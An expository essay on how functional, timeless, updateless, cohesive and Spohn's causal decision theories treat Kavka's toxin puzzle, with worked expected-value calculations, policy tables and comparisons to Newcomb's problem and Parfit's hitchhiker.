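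Functional decision theory still recommends drinking when you are nearly sure at midnight that you will drink, and so nearly sure of the money. Kavka's story includes the objection that you could then refuse after all, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection about Newcomb's boxes. A functional agent may be quite confident that the box is full because she is going to take only one. But when she considers taking two, she imagines her decision function giving a different output, and in that scenario the predictor has probably left the box empty. Similarly, her decision function might output a late switch to refusing the toxin, but if it did, an accurate midnight forecast would have included the switch.

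The same reasoning applies to dominance. Refusing is better by 10,000 dollars in each column of the payoff table, but only if you hold the payment fixed while the act changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They define a rival kind of dominance that lets the prediction change along with the output, and by that standard refusing does not dominate. This doesn't refute the causal theorist, who thinks you should hold the payment fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on the theory, acknowledges in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) that the dispute is over how to set up such comparisons. Neither side can therefore settle the matter by appealing to dominance.

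Other philosophers have argued that drinking is rational because the intention to drink is rational. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, by Levy, rejects two arguments for this view, one that treats the intention as a promise to yourself and one from the philosopher David Gauthier. FDT evaluates the output "drink" directly and counts the midnight intention among the things that would accompany it, so its argument doesn't depend on the act inheriting its rationality from the intention. Levy's conclusion therefore doesn't refute the FDT argument, although someone who shares Levy's view of the toxin could still reject FDT's rule.

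### After you have seen the money

The rules for EDT and CDT condition the expected value on the observation x, so an agent following either theory who has seen the million considers only scenarios in which it is there. In the rule for FDT, x appears only in the expression that names the function's output. When an FDT agent sees the million, she learns that she is choosing her function's output for the case where the money has arrived, but she still considers the scenarios in which it never came.

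Yudkowsky and Soares work this through for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent sees that both boxes are full and considers what to do. If she would take only box B on seeing this, the predictor gets it right with 99 per cent probability, and she receives a million dollars. With 1 per cent probability the predictor errs, and she finds box B empty. If she would then take both boxes, her expected payoff is 990,010 dollars, compared with 11,000 if she would also take both when they are full. One formula in their paper also conditions on the box being full, but this must be a slip, because the calculation that follows includes the possibility that it is empty.

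The toxin calculation has the same form if the scanner registers what you would do after learning that you had been paid. Let d be the probability that you would drink even after learning that you had not been paid.

- Output "drink" on seeing the money: r(M − c) + (1 − r)(−dc) = 980,100 − 100d
- Output "refuse" on seeing the money: (1 − r)M + r(−dc) = 10,000 − 9,900d

With this scanner, drinking after a missed payment would achieve nothing, so a functional agent would refuse in that case and d is 0. She expects 980,100 dollars from drinking and 10,000 from refusing, so she drinks. The first figure is 100 dollars higher than when she can't see whether she has been paid, because she now avoids a 10,000-dollar illness in the one case in a hundred where a scanner error denies her the payment.

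An agent who follows FDT can believe her bank statement, which shows that she has been paid, and still conclude that the account would probably be empty if she were going to refuse to drink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the scenarios she compares are not beliefs, and liken them to notes on scratch paper. She bases her choice on her conclusion about refusing, not on the fact that she has been paid. Whether that conclusion should still guide someone who already has the money depends on the arguments for adopting FDT.

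The same reasoning applies to her memory of the night before. An evidential agent who remembers intending to drink would learn little more from drinking, which is why Ellery Eells's argument may lead her to refuse. A functional agent treats that memory as another observation, from which she learns which output she is choosing. If that output were "refuse", the midnight forecast would probably have been different and she would have no such intention to remember.

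Parfit's hitchhiker is a useful check because Yudkowsky and Soares give a verdict on it themselves. They say that causal and evidential agents who can foresee keeping the money cannot honestly claim that they would pay, so the driver detects the lie and leaves them behind. The toxin puzzle has the same structure, since what you can sincerely say in the desert depends on your forecast of what you will do in the city, and the driver reads your sincerity. With their figures, the output "pay" has an expected cost of 10,990 dollars (990 for the likely fare and 10,000 for the 1 per cent risk of being left to die), compared with 990,000 dollars for the output "keep the money". A functional agent therefore pays even though she is already in the city, just as she drinks the toxin even though the money is already in the bank.

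Kavka requires an intention that doesn't depend on payment, which creates a complication that the hitchhiker problem lacks. Suppose the scanner registers an intention only in people who would drink whether or not they were paid. If you were certain that you would refuse on finding your account empty, the scanner would usually register no intention, whatever you would do on seeing the million. Drinking on seeing the million would then be worth 9,900 dollars and refusing 10,000, so you should refuse. This result requires near-certainty, since about one chance in ten thousand that you would drink unpaid is enough to restore the verdict to drink. It arises because the rule sets one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent sets her whole policy at once, though they think this makes a difference only in problems with several agents. The strict scanner seems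 to be a counterexample, since it involves only one agent.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky had treated known facts the same way some years earlier in timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summarizes the theory as choosing as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, including the output of every other instance and simulation of it.

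The argument for including such a computation in a causal graph again uses calculators. You set two calculators to work out 123 × 456 and send one to Mars and the other to Venus. You have inspected both completely but have not done the multiplication yourself. According to the standard theory of causal graphs, once you know everything that feeds into two separate events, you should learn nothing more about one by observing the other. Yet if you see that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the one on Venus shows. The graph must therefore be missing something, so Yudkowsky adds a variable for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

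In the toxin puzzle, the corresponding variable is the result of your reasoning about tomorrow, which you have not yet finished. You might know all your beliefs and desires at midnight and still not know what they imply about drinking. If you worked that out, you would learn something about the reading, so knowing your beliefs and desires does not by itself remove the connection the functional agent relies on.

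Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) then deals with consequences the agent already knows about. The agent holds fixed whatever went into her computation, including her beliefs and desires, and recalculates whatever comes out of it, even if she has already seen it happen. Once in the city, the hitchhiker still reasons that if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert. Likewise, a timeless agent in Kavka's story reasons that she would not have been paid if she were going to refuse the toxin, so she drinks it. FDT also leads to drinking, but it does so by making the observation part of the name of the output instead of recalculating a known fact.

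The scanner need not contain a perfect copy of you for this to work. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) allows a predictor to run a different computation, provided that its output matches the agent's. If the match is only probable, he adds a variable for whether it holds, a role r plays here. But *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the theory as incomplete for computations that reason about others without simulating them exactly. Your midnight forecast is one of these, since you don't exactly simulate what you will do the next afternoon. The arrow from tomorrow's output to tonight's forecast is plausible, but neither theory supplies a general method for deriving it.

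### Supposing what cannot be so

A deeper gap in FDT is that it requires reasoning from logically impossible suppositions, and philosophers have no agreed account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. If your decision function gives "drink" for tomorrow's inputs, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. To evaluate refusing, you have to suppose that the function gives "refuse" for the same inputs, which is a logically impossible supposition, or counterpossible.

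Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory's decision rule with an operator that makes a logical statement true and updates everything else to fit. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operator, so they instead assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the function's output, and apply Pearl's "do" operator to that graph. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has explained how to discover the logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The toxin derivation has the same problem, because its numbered steps amount to drawing the graph by hand.

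They offer two reasons not to despair: mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and an agent needs to answer only a narrow question, such as how a particular prediction would change if her output did. In the toxin puzzle, the question is whether you would have expected to drink if your reasoning was going to end in refusal. Most people would say no without needing a theory. That helps with Kavka's case but doesn't provide a method for harder ones.

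CDT has a related difficulty. Yudkowsky points out that if an agent's decision is a deterministic computation, every option except the one she takes is logically impossible, whichever theory she uses to compare them. In his view, a causal agent facing a perfect predictor imagines worlds she could already recognise as impossible, such as one where the prediction is wrong, whereas a timeless agent doesn't know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible until she has finished deciding.

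Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* argues that human agents can usually avoid the problem of impossible suppositions. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can refer to the particular function you actually use, or to whichever function you would be using in the situation you imagine. On the second reading, your algorithm could have recommended refusing, because you could have had a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading suits people better because they rarely know exactly how they make decisions. The first reading, which requires impossible suppositions, matters mainly for agents that know their own algorithm, as a program with access to its source code might.

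The second reading fits Kavka's story well. You imagine being someone whose reasoning leads them to refuse, and a scan of that person's brain at midnight would find no intention to drink. But the derivation then seems to compare two kinds of person. A causal theorist can agree that it would be better to be the kind who drinks and still deny that this gives you, as you are, a reason to drink.

For agents who do know their algorithm, Kocurek addresses a worry Schwarz raises in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that probabilities may stop making sense under an impossible supposition. If you suppose that a statement and its negation are both true, each seems to get a probability of 1, although the two should add up to 1. Kocurek responds by distinguishing what "not" means to the agent while she supposes the impossible from what it means to the theorist stating the laws of probability. The agent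 is exploring a different interpretation of her own terms, and the laws still hold in the theorist's language. Kocurek concedes that which interpretations count as reasonable depends on the context, so part of the problem remains.

Whatever account fills this gap only has to make payment slightly more likely when the output is "drink" than when it is "refuse". A difference of more than one percentage point is enough for functional decision theory to recommend drinking, as it is for the evidential agent.

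## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy for the toxin

If the scanner registers an intention only in people who would drink whether or not the money arrived, a functional agent who chooses one output at a time can end up refusing the toxin. The later form of updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this because the agent uses her prior beliefs to choose her responses to all possible bank statements together.

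### An agent that knows its own program

UDT began with Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on the online forum LessWrong. Dai asks you to imagine that you are the procedure an AI uses to make choices. You can read your own program, S, and you receive a string of data, X, containing all your memories and perceptions. You have to return an output, Y. Dai asks what the consequences would be if S returned Y rather than something else when given X.

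The most direct consequence is that any program that runs S on X will receive Y. There are also logical consequences for programs that run different code but give the same answer as S on all or some inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares later called this kind of connection subjunctive dependence. Dai treats the physical world as one more program with S running somewhere inside it, so preferences about the world become preferences about how that program runs. For each possible output, the agent estimates how the programs it cares about would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies these estimates and leaves open how it would work.

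The agent never explicitly updates its probabilities on X. It uses X only to work out where its output will take effect. Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks you for 100 dollars. On tails, it gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Someone who updates on this knows they can't get the 10,000 dollars and keeps the 100. Dai's agent, which starts with 100 dollars, still averages over both outcomes of the toss. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves it with nothing on heads and 10,100 dollars on tails, an average of 5,050, while refusing leaves it with 100 dollars either way, so it pays. If the predictor is imperfect, the agent pays as long as doing so raises the chance of the prize on tails by more than one percentage point, the same margin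 as in the toxin puzzle.

Dai's agent can still learn from evidence. In another example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and scores the agent on the probability it gives to red before each draw. The agent gets the best average score, over all the orders in which the balls could come out, by answering with the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is the same answer ordinary updating gives. The agent responds to what it sees whenever different responses are best after different observations, but its calculation still includes the cases it now knows did not happen.

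You can write Kavka's story as a program of this kind:

1. At midnight, the scanner forecasts what S will return in the afternoon.
2. If the forecast counts as an intention to drink, the payer adds 1,000,000 dollars to your account.
3. In the afternoon, the program runs S on your memories and your bank statement.
4. If S returns "drink", the program subtracts 10,000 dollars for the illness.

X includes your bank statement and your memory of what you intended at midnight, but you still consider the runs in which the payer adds nothing. However, the program doesn't specify how the scanner should treat an S that returns "drink" when the statement shows a million dollars and "refuse" when it shows nothing.

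### From single outputs to whole policies

In the 2009 version, the agent finds the best output for the input it has received. Dai assumed this would also produce the best overall plan, but then found a case where it doesn't. Someone copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

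Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and she gets nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, her two options look equally good, so she may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets anything. Dai's solution is to have each copy choose a complete policy, such as "A if you are number 1, B if you are number 2", and then follow the part that applies to her. Since both copies run the same calculation and break ties the same way, they choose the same policy and both get $10.

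McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions formally. In slightly different notation, they are:

- **UDT1:** on input X, return the output Y that maximises Σ P(E if S returns Y on X) × U(E).
- **UDT1.1:** find the policy f that maximises Σ P(E if S follows f) × U(E), then return f(X).

E is a possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, U(E) is the utility of that history, and P is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives it. The sum runs over all such histories. In UDT1.1, the agent doesn't need X until it has found the best policy, so it could do the whole calculation before receiving any input and remember the answer. From here on, "UDT" means UDT1.1.

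In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that an agent that chooses among policies can do at least as well as one that updates, and sometimes better. One available policy is to do whatever an updating agent would do, but the best policy is sometimes one that an updating agent can't follow. They describe UDT as combining policy selection with the idea that imagining a different choice means imagining that your algorithm gives a different output, along with whatever follows logically from that.

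The second idea is also the basis of FDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares count Dai among their forerunners. An agent using their preferred version of FDT, which also compares policies, makes the same choice about the toxin as an agent using UDT.

### The policies when you can see the payment

If you can't see your balance before deciding, UDT gives the familiar values of 980,000 dollars for drinking and 10,000 for refusing. If you can see it, you also have the option of drinking at one balance and refusing at the other. Dai did not apply UDT to the toxin, and the values below come from applying it to Kavka's story with the usual figures.

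To compare policies, we need to define r as the probability that the scanner classifies your policy correctly. So far, r has been the probability that the scanner's verdict matches what you go on to do. But if your policy is to drink only if you have the money, the verdict always matches, because a positive reading gets you paid, so you drink, and a negative one leaves you unpaid, so you refuse.

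Each policy's value depends on which policies the scanner counts as intending to drink. A strict scanner counts only the policy of drinking whether or not you are paid. A lenient scanner also counts the policy of drinking only if you are paid.

| Policy | Strict scanner | Lenient scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Always drink | rM − c = 980,000 | rM − c = 980,000 |
| Drink only if paid | (1 − r)(M − c) = 9,900 | r(M − c) = 980,100 |
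| Never drink | (1 − r)M = 10,000 | (1 − r)M = 10,000 |

Drinking only if unpaid is worth just 100 dollars with either scanner, so it can be ignored.

With a strict scanner, an agent who follows UDT always drinks. One time in a hundred, the scanner misreads her, and she sees from her empty account in the morning that she has missed the prize. She still drinks that afternoon, because her policy is worth 970,100 dollars more than drinking only if paid. Being willing to drink for nothing costs her an average of 100 dollars, a one per cent chance of a 10,000-dollar illness. Schwarz objects to FDT for treating observations like the empty account as irrelevant.

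The strict scanner also shows why the change from UDT1 to UDT1.1 matters for the toxin. An agent who sets one output at a time refuses on seeing the money if she is certain that she would refuse when unpaid. If she expects to refuse on seeing the money, then drinking on finding her account empty would reduce her expected payoff from 10,000 dollars to 100, so she refuses there too. If she instead expects to drink in both cases, she likewise has no reason to change either choice alone. Drinking in both cases is worth 970,000 dollars more than refusing in both, but she can't switch to it by changing one output at a time. An agent who compares whole policies can choose it directly. One person facing two possible bank statements has the same coordination problem as Dai's two copies.

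If the scanner is lenient, the best policy is to drink only if paid. It beats always drinking by 100 dollars, because you avoid the illness when the scanner wrongly withholds the money. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box only when you see the million is worth ten dollars more than always taking one box.

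Kavka presents the toxin as a puzzle about unconditional intentions, which suggests a strict scanner. But his wording of the offer requires only that you "intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon". In ordinary speech, someone who will go to a picnic unless it rains intends to go, at least if she expects good weather. Someone who will drink if paid, and is 99 per cent sure of being paid, seems to be in much the same position.

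You may not need to settle this before choosing. If s is your probability that the scanner is strict, drinking only if paid is worth 980,100 − 970,200s dollars. This falls below the value of always drinking once s exceeds about one in ten thousand. UDT therefore recommends planning to drink whether or not you are paid, unless you are almost certain that a conditional intention would count.

### A plan that makes either forecast true

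Suppose the payer replaces the scanner with a perfect predictor of the act itself and promises to pay exactly those people who will drink. If you always drink, you end up with 990,000 dollars, and if you never drink, you get nothing. But if you drink only if paid, the promise doesn't determine what happens. If the payer pays you, you will drink, and if he doesn't, you will refuse, so his prediction is correct either way. This policy could therefore be worth either 990,000 dollars or nothing, and the payer's rule has to specify which.

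The predictor in the transparent-box problem considers only what you would do on seeing both boxes full. If the predictor in the toxin puzzle likewise considers only what you would do if paid, someone who drinks only if paid gets the money. With a perfect predictor, this person does exactly as well as someone who always drinks, because the predictor never mistakenly leaves either of them unpaid.

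Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) makes the opposite assumption about a similar case from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. If you would take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing none, the predictor can in effect choose what you do. Meacham supposes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. If the payer in the toxin puzzle were stingy too, drinking only if paid would be worth nothing, and UDT would again recommend always drinking. Meacham also excludes people whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible.

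The difficulty remains if the scanner reads your intention instead of predicting your act. If you plan to drink only if paid, then at midnight you can expect to drink only if you expect to be paid. But the payer will pay you only if the scanner finds that you intend to drink. So you could consistently expect both to be paid and to drink, or expect neither.

A predictor that simulates you must choose what the simulated you sees. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers how this choice might affect the reasoning of causal and evidential agents. In the toxin puzzle, a predictor that shows the simulated you only a bank statement with a million dollars in the account works like a lenient scanner. A predictor that also simulates you seeing an empty account, and requires you to drink in both cases, works like a strict one.

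Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that can choose well even if the payer's rule is unclear. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each in turn, looks for a policy that it can prove would lead to that outcome. With a perfect predictor of the act, no policy leads to the best conceivable outcome, which is to be paid and then refuse to drink. The next best is to be paid and drink. The agent can prove that always drinking leads to this outcome, but it can't prove the same about drinking only if paid unless the payer's rule specifies this, so it chooses to always drink. This version of UDT must be able to tell whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do in general. It also doesn't handle chance well, so it doesn't help with a scanner that is right only 99 per cent of the time.

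### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

Meacham arrived at a similar theory through a debate about binding, the ability to commit yourself irrevocably to a course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision theory leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves, the theory is not at fault. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, over two minutes. She is better off eating each piece whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

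Meacham replies that this amounts to saying that Eve would be all right in a different situation. The same reply applies to the toxin puzzle. A causal theorist might blame the agent's loss on her inability to bind herself, but Kavka's contract forbids her from doing so by outside means, and the question is what to do under that contract.

Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells you to do what you would have bound yourself to do if you had been able to. It ranks strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem you might face, by their "cohesive expected utility":

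CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

Here s is a strategy, w is a possible way the world could be, and ic and iu are your initial degrees of belief and initial utilities. In the evidential version, ic(w : s) is your initial probability of w given that you follow s. The causal version replaces this with the probability of w on the causal supposition that you follow s. The theory doesn't require you to have made any plan or commitment beforehand, so following it doesn't break Kavka's contract.

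If your initial beliefs are those you held when you signed the contract, the evidential version gives the same values as the policy table. The causal version should also recommend drinking, because binding yourself before midnight would have helped cause the reading. But the causal version's recommendation depends on when the payer gets his information. Meacham points out that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined you before you were born, even a causal agent who could bind herself would take both boxes. She would also refuse the toxin if the payer relied on a forecast that old.

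Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show that choosing policies by their causal effects is not enough. A researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the AI pays 100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. A causal agent that chooses among policies still pays, because nothing it does now can affect what the researcher learned from the old code. A UDT agent refuses, because it treats the researcher's forecast as depending on the algorithm it is now running. For the same reason, it would drink Kavka's toxin even if the scan were years old, provided the scan still forecast its choice accurately.

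Both theories also need an account of which beliefs count as initial. Meacham considers the first beliefs you ever had, but finds that choice arbitrary and prefers the beliefs you ought to have with no evidence. He also mentions the initial beliefs of an ideal person in your situation. The policy table starts much later, when you already know about the offer and are uncertain only about the reading.

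A policy chosen from an earlier starting point also has to account for offers you never receive. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups Meacham's theory with FDT and challenges both with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. In a similar version of the toxin puzzle, a second billionaire could give a million dollars to anyone the scanner identifies as someone who would refuse the first billionaire's toxin.

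Suppose that, before hearing of either offer, you assigned probability a to meeting the first billionaire and b to meeting the second. Always drinking is worth 980,000a + 10,000b dollars, and never drinking is worth 10,000a + 990,000b. Drinking is better only if the first billionaire was at least about one per cent more likely than the second. An agent who updates would stop considering the second billionaire once she met the first, but an agent who follows UDT from that starting point would still take the second into account.

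Schwarz thinks that without more information about the world, we can't say which kind of problem you are more likely to face. A reader replied that people often offer trust to those they expect to honour it, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This is a good reason to expect offers like the one in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where the driver wants her fare, but a weaker reason to expect Kavka's billionaire, who gains nothing when you drink the toxin.

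## Spohn's argument that causal decision theorists should drink

Functional and updateless decision theory recommend drinking by letting last night's reading depend on something other than its causes. Spohn argues that a causal decision theorist can recommend drinking using ordinary causes alone, by treating the decision as an event with its own effects. Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn's 2012 paper first among earlier works with ideas reminiscent of functional decision theory, but Spohn had already made the argument in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), six years before Dai and Yudkowsky published their theories.

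### A decision with two effects

Spohn's version of the puzzle is milder than Kavka's. A scientist offers you 10,000 dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours, and a "cerebroscope" detects whether you have the intention. Spohn assumes that the money far outweighs the sickness. If avoiding the sickness were worth 10,000 dollars to you, you would only break even, so Kavka's million is the better prize to calculate with. In the 2003 version, you can't find out by noon whether the money has arrived, which makes it a *payment unseen* version.

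Spohn draws the story as a causal diagram, with variables for whether you drink, how you feel afterwards, what the cerebroscope reads and whether you get the reward. He compares four versions.

| Diagram | Arrows from cause to effect | Best act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Drinking → how you feel; reading → reward | Refuse |
| Backward arrow | The same, plus drinking → reading | Drink |
| Late decision | The ordinary arrows, plus decision at noon → drinking | Refuse |
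| Early decision | The ordinary arrows, plus decision before midnight → drinking and reading | Drink |

In the ordinary diagram, nothing connects drinking with the reading, so drinking only makes you sick. This is the usual causal argument against drinking. If the backward-arrow diagram were right, everyone would agree that you should drink, because drinking would bring about the reward. But that diagram seems to require an act at noon to influence a reading taken the midnight before, which Spohn agrees is absurd.

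Neither of these diagrams includes the intention, which is what the scientist pays for. Spohn adds it as a new kind of variable, which stands for the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that leads to a decision. He calls diagrams with such a variable "reflexive" because the agent reflects on what causes her own acts.

It now matters when you decide. If you decide only once you are in front of the glass, your decision comes too late to affect the cerebroscope, and you should refuse. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the reading and, the next day, the drinking. With Kavka's million and r at 0.99, deciding early to drink is worth 970,000 dollars more than waiting until noon and then refusing. The causal agent would have paid a lawyer that much at 11 p.m. to bind her to drink, but Spohn's agent can decide early without being bound.

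The argument requires decisions to have effects that don't pass through the acts they lead to. Spohn says it "stands and falls" with that possibility, and defends the possibility by pointing out that we read other people's intentions in their faces and gestures as well as in what they do. He adds in *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, the outline of a later research project, that the toxin is "not just a fancy case" for this reason. That seems right, and few causal theorists would deny it. They are more likely to object to his next step.

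### Where the backward arrow comes from

Spohn argues that the backward-arrow diagram is a shortened form of the early-decision diagram. If you delete a variable that caused two others, you normally draw an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. This arrow means that the two vary together because of the deleted variable, not that the first causes the second. Before using the diagram to choose an act, you also remove every arrow leading into that act, because you are about to settle it yourself.

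In the toxin puzzle, these two steps would erase the connection Spohn needs. The reading comes before the drinking, so deleting the decision leaves an arrow from the reading to the drinking, and the second step removes it. The result is the ordinary diagram again, on which the agent should refuse to drink. Spohn therefore changes the first step so that deleting the decision you are now making always adds arrows from the act to the decision's other effects, even earlier ones. The arrow from drinking to the reading then survives the second step. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it is only the trace of a common cause that the diagram leaves out.

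Spohn makes this change because he sees no reason to treat an early effect of the decision differently from a late one. If the cerebroscope instead worked in the evening, by detecting a trace that last night's decision had left in your brain, the unmodified rule would draw the arrow from the drinking to the reading and keep it.

A causal theorist can agree that the two cases should be treated alike and still refuse in both. You could remove the arrows leading into the act before deleting the decision. When you imagined refusing, you would then hold fixed last night's decision, and therefore the cerebroscope's reading, whether it worked at midnight or in the evening. So the appeal to timing does not by itself support drinking. Spohn's 2003 paper adds the missing premise that maximising the expected value of your act can conflict with maximising the expected value of your decision, and that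 when they conflict, only the second is rational.

Spohn's reply to Eells relies on the same premise. Eells argued that an agent who knows her own state of mind learns nothing more about the reading from her act. Spohn accepts that she knows what she is deciding, but he leaves this knowledge out of the calculation that leads to the decision, because her belief that she will drink depends on her intention to drink and so can't help her form that intention.

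### Is it still causal decision theory?

Spohn says his reasoning is causal, since every arrow in the early-decision diagram stands for an ordinary cause. He also denies that evidence generally matters to a choice. In his version of the smoking lesion problem, which has a gene in place of the lesion, he agrees with other causal theorists that you should smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, independently of smoking, he advises against smoking and even against wanting to. The correlation between smoking and cancer matters in this second case only because the agent's own state of mind causes both.

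The example also shows that the argument assumes you can change a desire or intention because doing so would benefit you. It would be better not to have a desire that causes cancer, but most people can't get rid of a desire by noticing that it is bad for them. Kavka thought the same about intentions, which is why the million dollars doesn't help you form one. In 2003, Spohn answered by defining intending to drink as being in a decision situation in which drinking is the best act. On this definition, you can form the intention by seeing that drinking is best, without any force of will. But drinking is best only if the shadow arrow belongs in the diagram, so someone who rejects the arrow still can't form the intention.

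Spohn rightly argues that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can't define CDT, since Eells's theory also recommends taking both and counts as a version of EDT. But if CDT means choosing the act with the best causal effects, Spohn's theory is not a version of it, because it recommends drinking, and the only effect of drinking at noon is sickness. He keeps the causal theorist's view of what causes what but applies the rule to decisions instead of acts. Whether his theory should be called CDT matters less than whether a decision can be separate enough from the act to have its own value.

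### Committed all along

Spohn applies the argument to Newcomb's problem by supposing that your decision causes the prediction, whereas Eells had assumed that an unknown earlier cause produced both. Deciding to take one box then makes it likely that the million is there, just as deciding early to drink makes payment likely.

One objection is that people usually hear about the boxes only when they are standing in front of them, after the predictor has left. Spohn replies that even if you start deliberating only then, you may have been "committed to one-box all along", and your deliberation only reveals this to you. He compares this commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held for years without considering the question.

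Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part and that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't share it. Kavka's payer asks for a decision before midnight and gives you time to make one.

In his 2003 paper, Spohn explains in more detail how such a commitment could affect the predictor. The predictor has watched you behave rationally for years and infers that you will do so again. She knows that rationality requires taking only one box, so she fills it. Spohn doesn't claim that you must see the situation this way, since nobody has said how the predictor works. If she instead relies on something that causes your decision, such as your upbringing, Eells's diagram is the right one and you should take both boxes.

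This explanation works only if the behaviour the predictor has observed already commits you to one-boxing, which is what Spohn is trying to establish. A predictor who had studied Spohn in 1990, when he was a convinced two-boxer, would presumably have left the box empty. Spohn could reply that he was not yet fully rational about such cases. But then a person's general good sense is poor evidence of whether they will one-box, and most of the experts the predictor might study would mislead her.

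A repeated version of the game partly motivated Spohn. If you play once a day for a hundred days and always take one box, you could earn a hundred million dollars. On the standard causal argument, you will take both boxes on the last day whatever you did earlier, so you will also take both on the day before, and so on back to the first. A predictor who knows this leaves the box empty every time, and you finish with a hundred thousand dollars. Spohn found it absurd to call this the rational result.

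### Deciding without reconsidering

The toxin argument depends on whether you can make a decision tonight that rules out reconsidering tomorrow. By Spohn's demanding standard, you have decided only if you intend to keep to the decision and refuse to reopen it, and don't even entertain the thought that you might reconsider. If you secretly hope that your throat will close so that you can't swallow the toxin, Spohn thinks the scientist may rightly withhold the money. But if you intend to drink and your throat closes against your will, you have still earned it.

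Spohn argues that the agent can't plan to make two decisions, one at midnight to drink and one at noon to refuse, even though an observer can count two. He gives the example of a woman who sincerely intends to marry her fiancé and, two weeks later, just as firmly intends not to. Her first intention was real, but if she had expected to decide again, she would not yet have decided. In the same way, you may change your mind about the toxin, but you can't include that change in tonight's plan and still intend to drink.

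This explains what it takes to have decided, but not how someone who understands the offer could decide to drink. Spohn points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or choose a holiday months ahead. He is right that these are real decisions, but such plans would usually still look sensible if you reconsidered them, so you lose nothing by not doing so. In the toxin puzzle, you know tonight that if you reconsidered at noon, you would favour refusing.

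Spohn acknowledges the difficulty in his 2003 paper, which includes a dialogue between a defender of his view and a sceptic called "opposing wisdom". The sceptic suggests that we keep to old decisions only because we would make them again or because reconsidering is too much trouble. The defender asks whether the sceptic is sure that these are the only reasons, but names no others. When the sceptic says that you can decide again when it is time to drink, the defender answers, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't." He even grants that refusing to drink maximises expected utility if you structure the problem as a decision at noon. Asked at the end whether he believes every word of this, he says he doesn't know how he could tell.

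Spohn's proposal differs from precommitment. Unlike Odysseus, who was tied to the mast, Spohn's agent remains free to refuse the toxin. He relies on what Spohn calls "commitment power", the ability to stay decided without outside help. Spohn thinks that resisting the Sirens would require a superhuman amount of this power, that taking only one box in Newcomb's problem requires very little, and that drinking the toxin requires an amount in between. The sceptic in the dialogue suggests telling a friend to return the money if you don't drink. The defender objects that this would treat his own rationality as something to guard against.

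Readers discussing Spohn's 2012 paper online have argued over whether people can bind themselves by deciding. One wrote that a past decision is only a recommendation from a close friend, which you are free to ignore. People who swear to do the dishes tomorrow often don't, this reader argued, and in the toxin puzzle you have a reason to break your word that comes from rational calculation rather than laziness. The reader added that if people can't bind themselves this way, rationality can't require them to.

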